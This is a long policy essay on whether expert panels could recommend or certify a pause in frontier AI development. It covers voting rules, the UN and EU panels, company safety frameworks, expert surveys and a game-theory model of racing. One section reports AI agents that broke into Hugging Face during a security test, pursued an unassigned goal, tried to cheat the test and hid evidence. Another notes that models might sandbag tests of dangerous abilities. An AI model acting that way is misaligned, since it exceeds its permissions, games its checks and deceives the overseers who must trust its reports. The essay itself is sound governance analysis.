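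Such a rule would give the drafters considerable power. On a council of forty members, two-thirds is twenty-seven votes. If twenty members supported a sentence stating that the evidence would justify a pause and twenty opposed it, neither side would have the votes to overturn the drafters' decision to include it or leave it out. The opponents' best option would be the final vote, in which any fourteen members could block the whole report. They might get the sentence removed just by threatening to do so. Dissenting footnotes would make that threat less tempting, because opponents could have their objection printed instead.

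Critics have focused more on independence than on voting. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the July report left unresolved how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Publishing the panel's procedures would answer part of this, because readers who knew how it settled disputed sentences could judge whether members from industry, or from any one country, had unusual influence over them.

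### The panel's first emergency

The panel soon had a crisis to comment on. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which plan and act on their own to reach a goal, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking a security test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

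The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded on 21 September with its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. As quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief concluded that the agents had together pursued a goal their developers never assigned, tried to cheat on the test and gone to extreme lengths to hide the evidence. The panel found failures in how OpenAI had isolated its network, handled credentials, monitored the agents and responded. It also warned that better planning could make the problem worse, because such a system would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

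The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does not report a call for a halt, and neither does Common Dreams. The announcement points to practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but says these may not be enough. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable.

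That position is careful, but it doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof, and the case for a pause depends on that. The brief supports a pause if developers have to show that their agents are controllable, because the panel could not give that assurance, but not if those who want a pause have to show that disaster is likely. The President's Council on Bioethics argued over the same question for much of a morning in 2002, but its members were free to choose a side. A panel that may not prescribe policy has to leave that choice to governments.

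Some members' public remarks suggest that they would not easily agree on a pause anyway. Asked about recent warnings that AI could kill everyone, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She was objecting to the tone of the warnings, though, and could still support limits on particular experiments. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagreed about the extrapolations. A pause to prevent a future loss of control would rest largely on extrapolation.

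In an emergency, the panel would also rely on briefs, which Oweke notes receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released this brief as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders could have it during their annual meeting in New York.

The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2027, when it reviews the wider agreement on digital policy from which the panel came. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly takes no decision. The panel's next annual report is due for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report*, so its members will present findings, welcome or not, to governments shortly before those governments may decide the panel's future.

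### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. An international panel of experts advises him under written principles and procedures, according to the UK government notice *International AI Safety Report*. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies, so, like the UN panel, it could not call for a pause.

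The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement by describing the range of expert opinion. The 2025 edition explained that some experts thought a loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This gives a government more information than a compromise sentence would, but it does not show how many experts held each view. A government also cannot treat the safety report and the UN panel's report as independent confirmation of each other. The same scientist leads both, and the UN panel cites the 2026 safety report for its central argument that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act on it.

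### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel has a more direct connection to a halt. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the European Commission selects its members for their expertise, and they must be independent of companies that supply AI. Article 90 allows the panel to send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk or meets the Act's conditions for models with systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission adopted rules for issuing alerts in March 2025.

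After receiving an alert and informing a board of member states, the Commission may demand documents from the company and evaluate the model. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It doesn't have to do any of this, but the alert puts a reasoned warning from independent experts on record. The panel needs only grounds for suspicion to send one, a much lower standard than the consensus that other bodies would want before making a public statement about danger.

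An alert still falls short of a recommendation to pause frontier development, because it concerns one model from one company. The Act also generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the panel could help take a dangerous model off sale in Europe while the company kept training its successor elsewhere. In theory, the panel could send the Commission alerts about every leading model at once, which would come close to requesting a general halt, but each alert would need its own facts.

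### Who can stop a model inside a company?

A company can stop its own work sooner than any government could, and it is the first to know when something has gone wrong. The leading developers have rules for stopping, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that the companies set their own danger thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept the advice. A safety committee of the board of directors can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. If a model reaches the highest danger level, "critical", OpenAI is to halt the model's further development until it has specified safeguards that OpenAI itself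 judges adequate.

OpenAI paused some of its own work several times in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. In September it paused training of its most capable models and promised to resume only when confident that it had added enough safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that the company had also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

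These were real halts, and the September one had a condition for ending. But OpenAI announced its pauses in the company's name, so the announcements don't show whether the advisory group had asked for them, whether its members were divided, or whether the board had to insist. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to publish the reasoning behind major releases. Employees could request a summary of the advisory group's recommendations, but the framework gave the public no such right. A decision not to release a model could therefore leave less of a public record than a decision to release it, making it harder to learn how such groups reach a halt.

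Anthropic, another leading developer, promised in 2023 to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company has reason not to pause alone, since doing so may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But if several companies adopted the same rule, at most one could have a significant lead over all the others, and if they were evenly matched, none would pause. The rule makes a halt least likely when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

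Outside auditors might provide some of the missing scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could find that a company had broken its own rules, and a board committee could press for a halt. But neither would have reason to consider whether the whole industry should stop, and the accord is not legally enforceable.

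| Body | Who chooses its members? | What can it produce? | Who decides what happens next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Annual reports and briefs, without prescribing policy | Governments |
| International AI Safety Report | The UK chose the chair, whom a panel of experts advises | A summary of research | Governments |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | An alert about a particular model | The Commission |
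| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company | A recommendation about the company's own models | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule |

### Who could certify a scientific consensus?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". Bengio signed the statement in his own name, but he cannot call for a halt in the reports of the panel he co-chairs.

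The statement describes a moratorium that would continue until a condition was met. One of its supporters, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The signatories left open who would decide that the condition had been met. If nobody has that job, the prohibition could continue after scientists had reached agreement, or a government could simply declare that they had.

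Organisers of scientific meetings already announce consensus on narrower matters. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a meeting of experts that May, presents a "global understanding" of the most important research problems. Agreeing on what to study is comparatively easy, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous and someone who thinks it is probably safe can want the same experiment. The host of such a meeting also decides whom to invite. That is acceptable for a research agenda, but a certificate ending a worldwide ban would have little credibility if its opponents could say that the host had picked the scientists.

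Even with an agreed group of experts, "broad" needs a number. Suppose that twenty-eight members of a forty-member panel think superintelligence could be developed safely, four think it could not, and eight are undecided. Those twenty-eight are 70% of the panel but almost 88% of the members with an opinion. A rule requiring three-quarters would keep the ban if undecided members counted toward the total and lift it if they did not. It would make sense to count them with the opponents, since the aim is to avoid an irreversible mistake, but supporters of AI development could fairly ask for that to be settled before anyone voted.

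Getting reliable evidence is a harder problem for these bodies than counting their members' views. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models may recognise when they are being tested, and could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers are developing ways to look for deception in a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access. Without that access, scientists could agree that a system was safe and be wrong for the same reason.

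A version of Elizabeth Blackburn's objection to the cloning moratorium, that only the forbidden experiments could supply the evidence, can also be made against the ban. Nobody can test a superintelligent system before someone builds it. The ban would still allow work on weaker systems, which could teach researchers a great deal about control, but they could not be sure the lessons would carry over. The panel raised the same doubt in September, when it left open whether today's safeguards would work on agents that could understand them and plan around them.

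Governments could involve a scientific panel without asking it to prescribe a policy. They could agree on a prohibition and on what would end it, then ask the UN panel only whether the evidence met that standard. The panel told governments in July that it was ready to take on new tasks, but it would first need a voting rule and a way to record dissent. Both would matter far more than they do now, because every government and company with an interest in the panel's answer would also have an interest in who was appointed to it.

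On present evidence, the panel would not recommend a pause. In its July report, it found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI were lacking, and that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions. A finding like this is enough to keep an existing halt in place but not to start one. Governments would still have to decide whether the lack of a guarantee is a reason to stop.

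On the day the panel published its brief, twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres noted their call to explore an international body that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds, dpa-AFX reported. Such a body could provide a step between a scientific finding and a decision to halt development. Its usefulness would depend on the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. According to the UN panel, institutions in the United States produced fifty-nine notable models in 2025, those in China thirty-five, and those in the rest of the world thirteen.

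Scientists cannot certify the statement's second condition, public buy-in. In the United States, presidential bioethics commissions used to hear from the public and examine conflicts over values as well as evidence, but the last one closed in 2017. About five years later, in *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, Wolf, Charo and colleagues asked for a new one that would also study the use of AI in medicine. Rebecca Dresser, who had voted for the cloning moratorium in 2002, was a co-author.

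In the late 1980s, Congress set up a bioethics committee under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The board could not agree on how to fill a vacancy, and the committee's work stopped. If a body with a similar board had to certify public support before a ban on superintelligence could be lifted, a quarrel over one appointment could keep the ban in force regardless of what scientists or the public thought.

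## Do the lessons of biomedical panels apply to AI?

A panel drawn at random from AI researchers would probably vote against a pause in frontier development. In a survey by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI, 70% of researchers opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. If the other 30% all supported such a pause, a random panel of seventeen would have a majority for it about one time in twenty-five. The moratorium did well on the President's Council on Bioethics in 2002 because it was the median member's position, but the median researcher in this survey opposed a pause.

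RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the 70% as people who either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one, and some of the latter might vote for a halt that looked enforceable. In the same survey, 82% thought the public should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, if private companies developed it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% were in the 70% and also wanted public control. The survey predates the events of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

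Even so, AI experts in 2026 seemed more willing to prepare for a slowdown than to begin one. That July, employees of several rival companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for "pacing" AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

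Interviews from the previous summer had shown a similar pattern. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", but almost all favoured rules on transparency.

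A researcher can believe that a danger is real without supporting a halt, or even thinking that others have judged the danger correctly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

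The public favors tighter restrictions than specialists do. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted work on superhuman AI to stop until it was proved safe, or to stop permanently, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that the public, on average, wanted governments to discourage the development of AI that might have experiences of its own, while AI researchers did not. The researchers were even more opposed to a government ban, though they wanted developers to adopt safeguards immediately. A panel with many lay members could therefore reach a different result from a panel of specialists.

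### Eight weeks of argument

Experts also disagree about how soon AI will match people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the panel does agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, was 2047.

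Events had changed these people's forecasts only a little. In two rounds nine months apart, 264 of the experts and superforecasters rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Between rounds, the experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and 74% of the group stayed within one level of their first answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. Evidence could therefore make every expert more certain without reducing their disagreement.

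In April and May 2023 the institute tried prolonged debate. It recruited eleven people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery, and eleven who were seriously worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the worried participants were experts in the field. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

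The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public, not anything a sceptic had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change minds on both sides. The answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of more than twenty. Much of the disagreement came from more general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

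The experiment was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed. A real panel would also have members in the middle, like the three who decided the council's result in 2002. People with different forecasts also don't always favour different policies. Some sceptics found their own low estimates worryingly high, and one thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying as they would to a 25% chance.

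### Why people signed the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories for their reasons in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a university course. They emailed 143, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The sample is small, unrepresentative and weighted towards the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it shows that people can support the same request for many different reasons.

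Almost none of the signatories who replied had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought the letter's request and reasons were both wrong but expected it to have an impact. Another computer scientist, Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to alert regulators, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Respondents worried about disinformation, lost jobs, badly paid content moderators and the power of a few companies, as well as loss of control.

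They also wanted different policies. James Koppel, a software specialist, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4 at all. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop, but wanted regulators to be able to examine its data and training methods. The pause was a compromise between these positions, much as the moratorium had been in 2002.

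The council's ten votes were nevertheless better evidence than these signatures, because the council named its dissenters and printed its members' statements beside the recommendation. The signatories' views on what should happen after the six-month pause would have surprised anyone who assumed they supported a pause. Some people who refused to sign shared the signatories' concerns. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), critics of the 2023 letters on AI risk accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, complained that the letters neglected present harms, and pointed out that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own.

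### Seven conditions for comparison

Seven conditions affect how far the biomedical cases can guide a panel on AI. The biomedical and biotechnology cases did not all meet them.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The options lie on one line | Research cloning, 2002, on the likeliest rankings | Engineered wildlife, 2025, where many members probably backed both a halt and case-by-case review |
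| The dispute is about readiness, not only principle | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Fetal tissue transplants, 1988 |
| People can define and observe the activity | Recombinant DNA, 1974, which had precise definitions but no inspections | Gain-of-function research, 2025 |
| Those who must stop answer to one authority | Federally funded virus research, 2014 | Germline editing worldwide |
| The halt is long enough for the evidence | Federally funded virus research, 2014 | Research cloning, if only the forbidden experiments could provide the evidence |
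| The expiry rule is clear | Research cloning, 2002 | The World Health Organization committee's "at this time", 2019 |
| The panel works faster than the technology changes | Research cloning, 2002 | H5N1 influenza, 2011, when the papers were already written |

### Is there a middle position on AI?

Some of the disagreement about AI can be placed on a single scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports how experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI (average 3.4), while those who would never build AGI averaged 1.8. If a panel's members differed in this way, it could order them from permissive to restrictive and find the median.

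But the AAAI respondents who opposed a pause and wanted public control cared about who owns the technology as well as how fast it develops. Critics of the pause letter cared more about the harms of existing systems. If a panel offers only permission, a pause or a ban, members with these views must vote on a question they consider secondary, and the panel will learn little about what they want.

AI seems to meet the condition about readiness better than cloning did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for a worldwide halt on frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers extinction a likely result of the present course. Even so, a technical discovery could in theory change their recommendation, whereas no discovery would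 have made Robert George accept research cloning.

The 2023 experiment makes this difference less important than it seems. Its participants disagreed about facts, and eight weeks of discussion barely changed their views. A four-year halt to settle a factual question could therefore leave experts as divided as before, as could a halt to settle a moral one. Some AI experts would also never build AGI, so the opposition is not only about readiness.

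### What would have to stop, and who could stop it?

The 2023 letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was less precise than the two types of experiment biologists named in 1974, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it. Olivier Blanchard, a member of the Kent Clark Center's panel of economists, was uncertain about slowing AI and wrote that he was not sure what a slowdown would mean in practice or how anyone could enforce it.

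AI development may be easier to monitor than biological research, at least for now. A laboratory can clone an embryo in a single room, while training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Barnett and Scher would therefore base a halt on monitoring chips and restricting their use, though they concede that AI projects could become harder to detect. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed feared AI systems doing the research on their successors. This is harder to detect than large-scale training because it can look like ordinary software work inside a company.

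No single authority covers everyone who would have to pause AI development. The American government could pause some virus research in 2014 because the laboratories depended on its money, but AI companies raise their own. Congress could forbid American companies to train larger models, but it has no power over Chinese companies. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, told Struckman and Kupiec that one was unlikely partly because companies did not trust each other to do the same.

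### How long would be long enough?

Proposals to restrain AI differ enormously in length:

| Proposal | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Dangerous frontier AI work worldwide | Justified confidence in safety, possibly after decades |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not before broad scientific consensus and strong public support |
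| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Arrival of superintelligence, by slowing research | 2040 |

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, does not think people can prevent superintelligence, but wants to delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The effects of a delay depend on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. With a halt until 2040, someone who expects it within a few years would give up more than a decade of possible benefits and gain the same time to prepare. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doesn't expect even AGI until about 2050, and might think the same halt would have almost no downside, or would be pointless. In 2002, by contrast, nobody on the council doubted that scientists could soon make cloned embryos if the law let them.

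The awaited evidence is also unlikely to arrive during a halt. In the 2023 experiment, one of the questions most likely to narrow the gap was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that AI systems could act on their own in certain dangerous ways. If governments stopped development, the testers would have no systems more capable than the existing ones to examine, and the question would remain unanswered. Elizabeth Blackburn raised the same objection to the cloning moratorium.

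The expiry rules are also unclear. The 2023 letter had an end date, but it said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. If nobody was confident after six months, the end date would have allowed work to resume while the letter's own condition still ruled it out. As quoted by SiliconANGLE, the 2025 statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists agree and the public accepts it. Read literally, this wording would permit governments to end the prohibition once both conditions were met but not require them to.

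### A panel's six months

The President's Council on Bioethics first met in January 2002 and reported in July. Cloning changed little in those six months, so members could still rely in July on the evidence they had read in January. The United Nations panel cites a doubling every four to seven months in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At that rate, the tasks would become 1.8 to 2.8 times as long in the six months a similar council would take to report.

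The measurements that an AI panel depends on can change while it is still working, as they did during a Forecasting Research Institute survey that opened on 20 April 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. When the survey opened, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The model already existed when the survey opened, so AI had not doubled its abilities in eighteen days, but the panel's year-end forecast was nearly out of date before all the answers were in.

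The median expert also gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. If the trend the UN panel cites applied to this measure, AI would reach that level in only another five to ten months. Either progress will slow sharply or the forecast was much too cautious, and a panel deciding whether to recommend a halt would need to know which.

A judgement about readiness can go out of date as models change, but a view about whether people should ever build superintelligence doesn't depend on this year's models. A panel could partly avoid this problem by recommending that developers stop when a system shows a particular ability, instead of naming today's models. This approach would depend on tests that can detect the ability in time.

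### What carries over

The strongest reason to apply the lessons of biomedical panels to AI is that panel members often agreed on an action for different reasons, and AI experts already do the same. The median voter theorem also doesn't depend on the subject under debate, so a time-limited halt could win on a divided AI panel in the same way it did in 2002.

The 2023 experiment is good evidence that AI experts will not soon agree about catastrophe. In such cases, Stix and Maas would have experts cooperate on a shared practical problem instead. Barnett and Scher suggest one, which is building the ability to halt AI. They argue that this should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need for a halt, since humanity might change its mind. Their "Off Switch" includes the technical means, laws and institutions for monitoring and restricting AI. The company employees who wrote to Washington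 in July 2026 asked for something similar, although many of them apparently did not want a pause. People who disagree about a halt can therefore support much of the same preparation.

This agreement is probably fragile, because agreeing is easy while nobody proposes to use the switch. Somebody would eventually have to decide when to use it, and the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on that kind of rule. In the debate over mirror life, scientists likewise agreed not to make the organism but disagreed about which earlier experiments to stop.

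### Where the comparison breaks down

The most common objection to applying these lessons to AI is competition. A country that gave up research cloning in 2002 risked losing some scientists and perhaps some treatments, but nobody thought research cloning would let a rival dominate the world. Some governments and companies think superintelligence would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. By this argument, a panel's recommendation matters little, because no state will follow it unless its rivals do.

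Much of the relevant knowledge is also private. Members of the 2002 council could read most of the research on cloning in journals, but the best evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies that build it. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Outsiders can't easily tell whether insiders have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, are too close to the work, or have products to promote. Putting company researchers on a panel would bring in some of that private knowledge, but it would also bring in their employers' interests.

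Finally, a short pause on AI may not be anyone's second choice. The seven council members who wanted to ban research cloning accepted a four-year moratorium because it gave them part of what they wanted. Someone who thinks making AI safe will take decades may see little value in a six-month pause, and may fear that its failure would discredit a longer one. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead may rank racing first, an enforced worldwide ban second, and a pause that lets rivals catch up last. If enough members rank a pause last, it can lose to permission, or majority preferences can form a cycle in which each option loses to another.

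### Can a moratorium serve a state's own interest?

Roussel and colleagues dispute the claim that competition rules out a halt. In their model, two states each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A racing state is more likely to get there first, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and ruins both. A state that pauses runs no risk of losing control. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1, and the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything, or more if the winner's advantage is smaller. If there is a catastrophe, each state gets −*C*.

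Suppose that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and the better-placed state is fairly sure to win. The formulas then give each state these average payoffs:

| What the state does | What its rival does | Payoff if *C* = 1 | Payoff if *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

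The competition argument applies if a catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good (*C* = 1). Each state then does better by racing whatever its rival does, and both end up with a payoff of 0.28 when they could have had 0.50 if both paused. If a catastrophe is three times as bad, racing against a state that has paused brings only 0.33, so neither state gains by breaking a joint pause. But each would still race if it expected the other to, so the outcome depends on trust.

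In this example, a joint pause becomes stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6, and a state would pause even against a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 8.9. With more uncertainty about who would win, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2. If one state would win nine times in ten when both made the same choice, it would stop racing once *C* reached about 1, but the state behind would continue until *C* reached about 3.7, so the losing government would need more persuading.

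These thresholds depend on generous assumptions, though they look easy to reach if a catastrophe means extinction. In the model, a pause removes all danger, and delaying the benefits of AI does no harm. The states also keep competing during the pause, and one of them still reaches superintelligence safely, so the pause is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold of 1.6 would rise to 2.9. The formulas also assume that a state gains speed only in proportion to the risk it takes, so racing with little risk would bring little advantage. Rival governments may not believe this.

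The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the institute that published the 2025 statement. The paper acknowledges that real states choose repeatedly, that leaders facing elections may prefer short-term gains, and that a state that loses the race may still build its own system. It predicts that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. The model also omits verification, though a government would be unlikely to trust a rival's pause without it.

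In this model, whether a joint pause holds can depend in practice on how dangerous governments believe uncontrolled AI to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger has been rising, citing the letters of 2023, opinion polls, the declaration that twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These show concern, but founding an institute to test AI models is a much smaller step than agreeing to stop building them. An expert panel could raise or lower governments' estimates of the danger, but it would have to persuade the governments on both sides of the race. In the 2023 experiment, eight weeks of argument barely changed the views of participants on either side.
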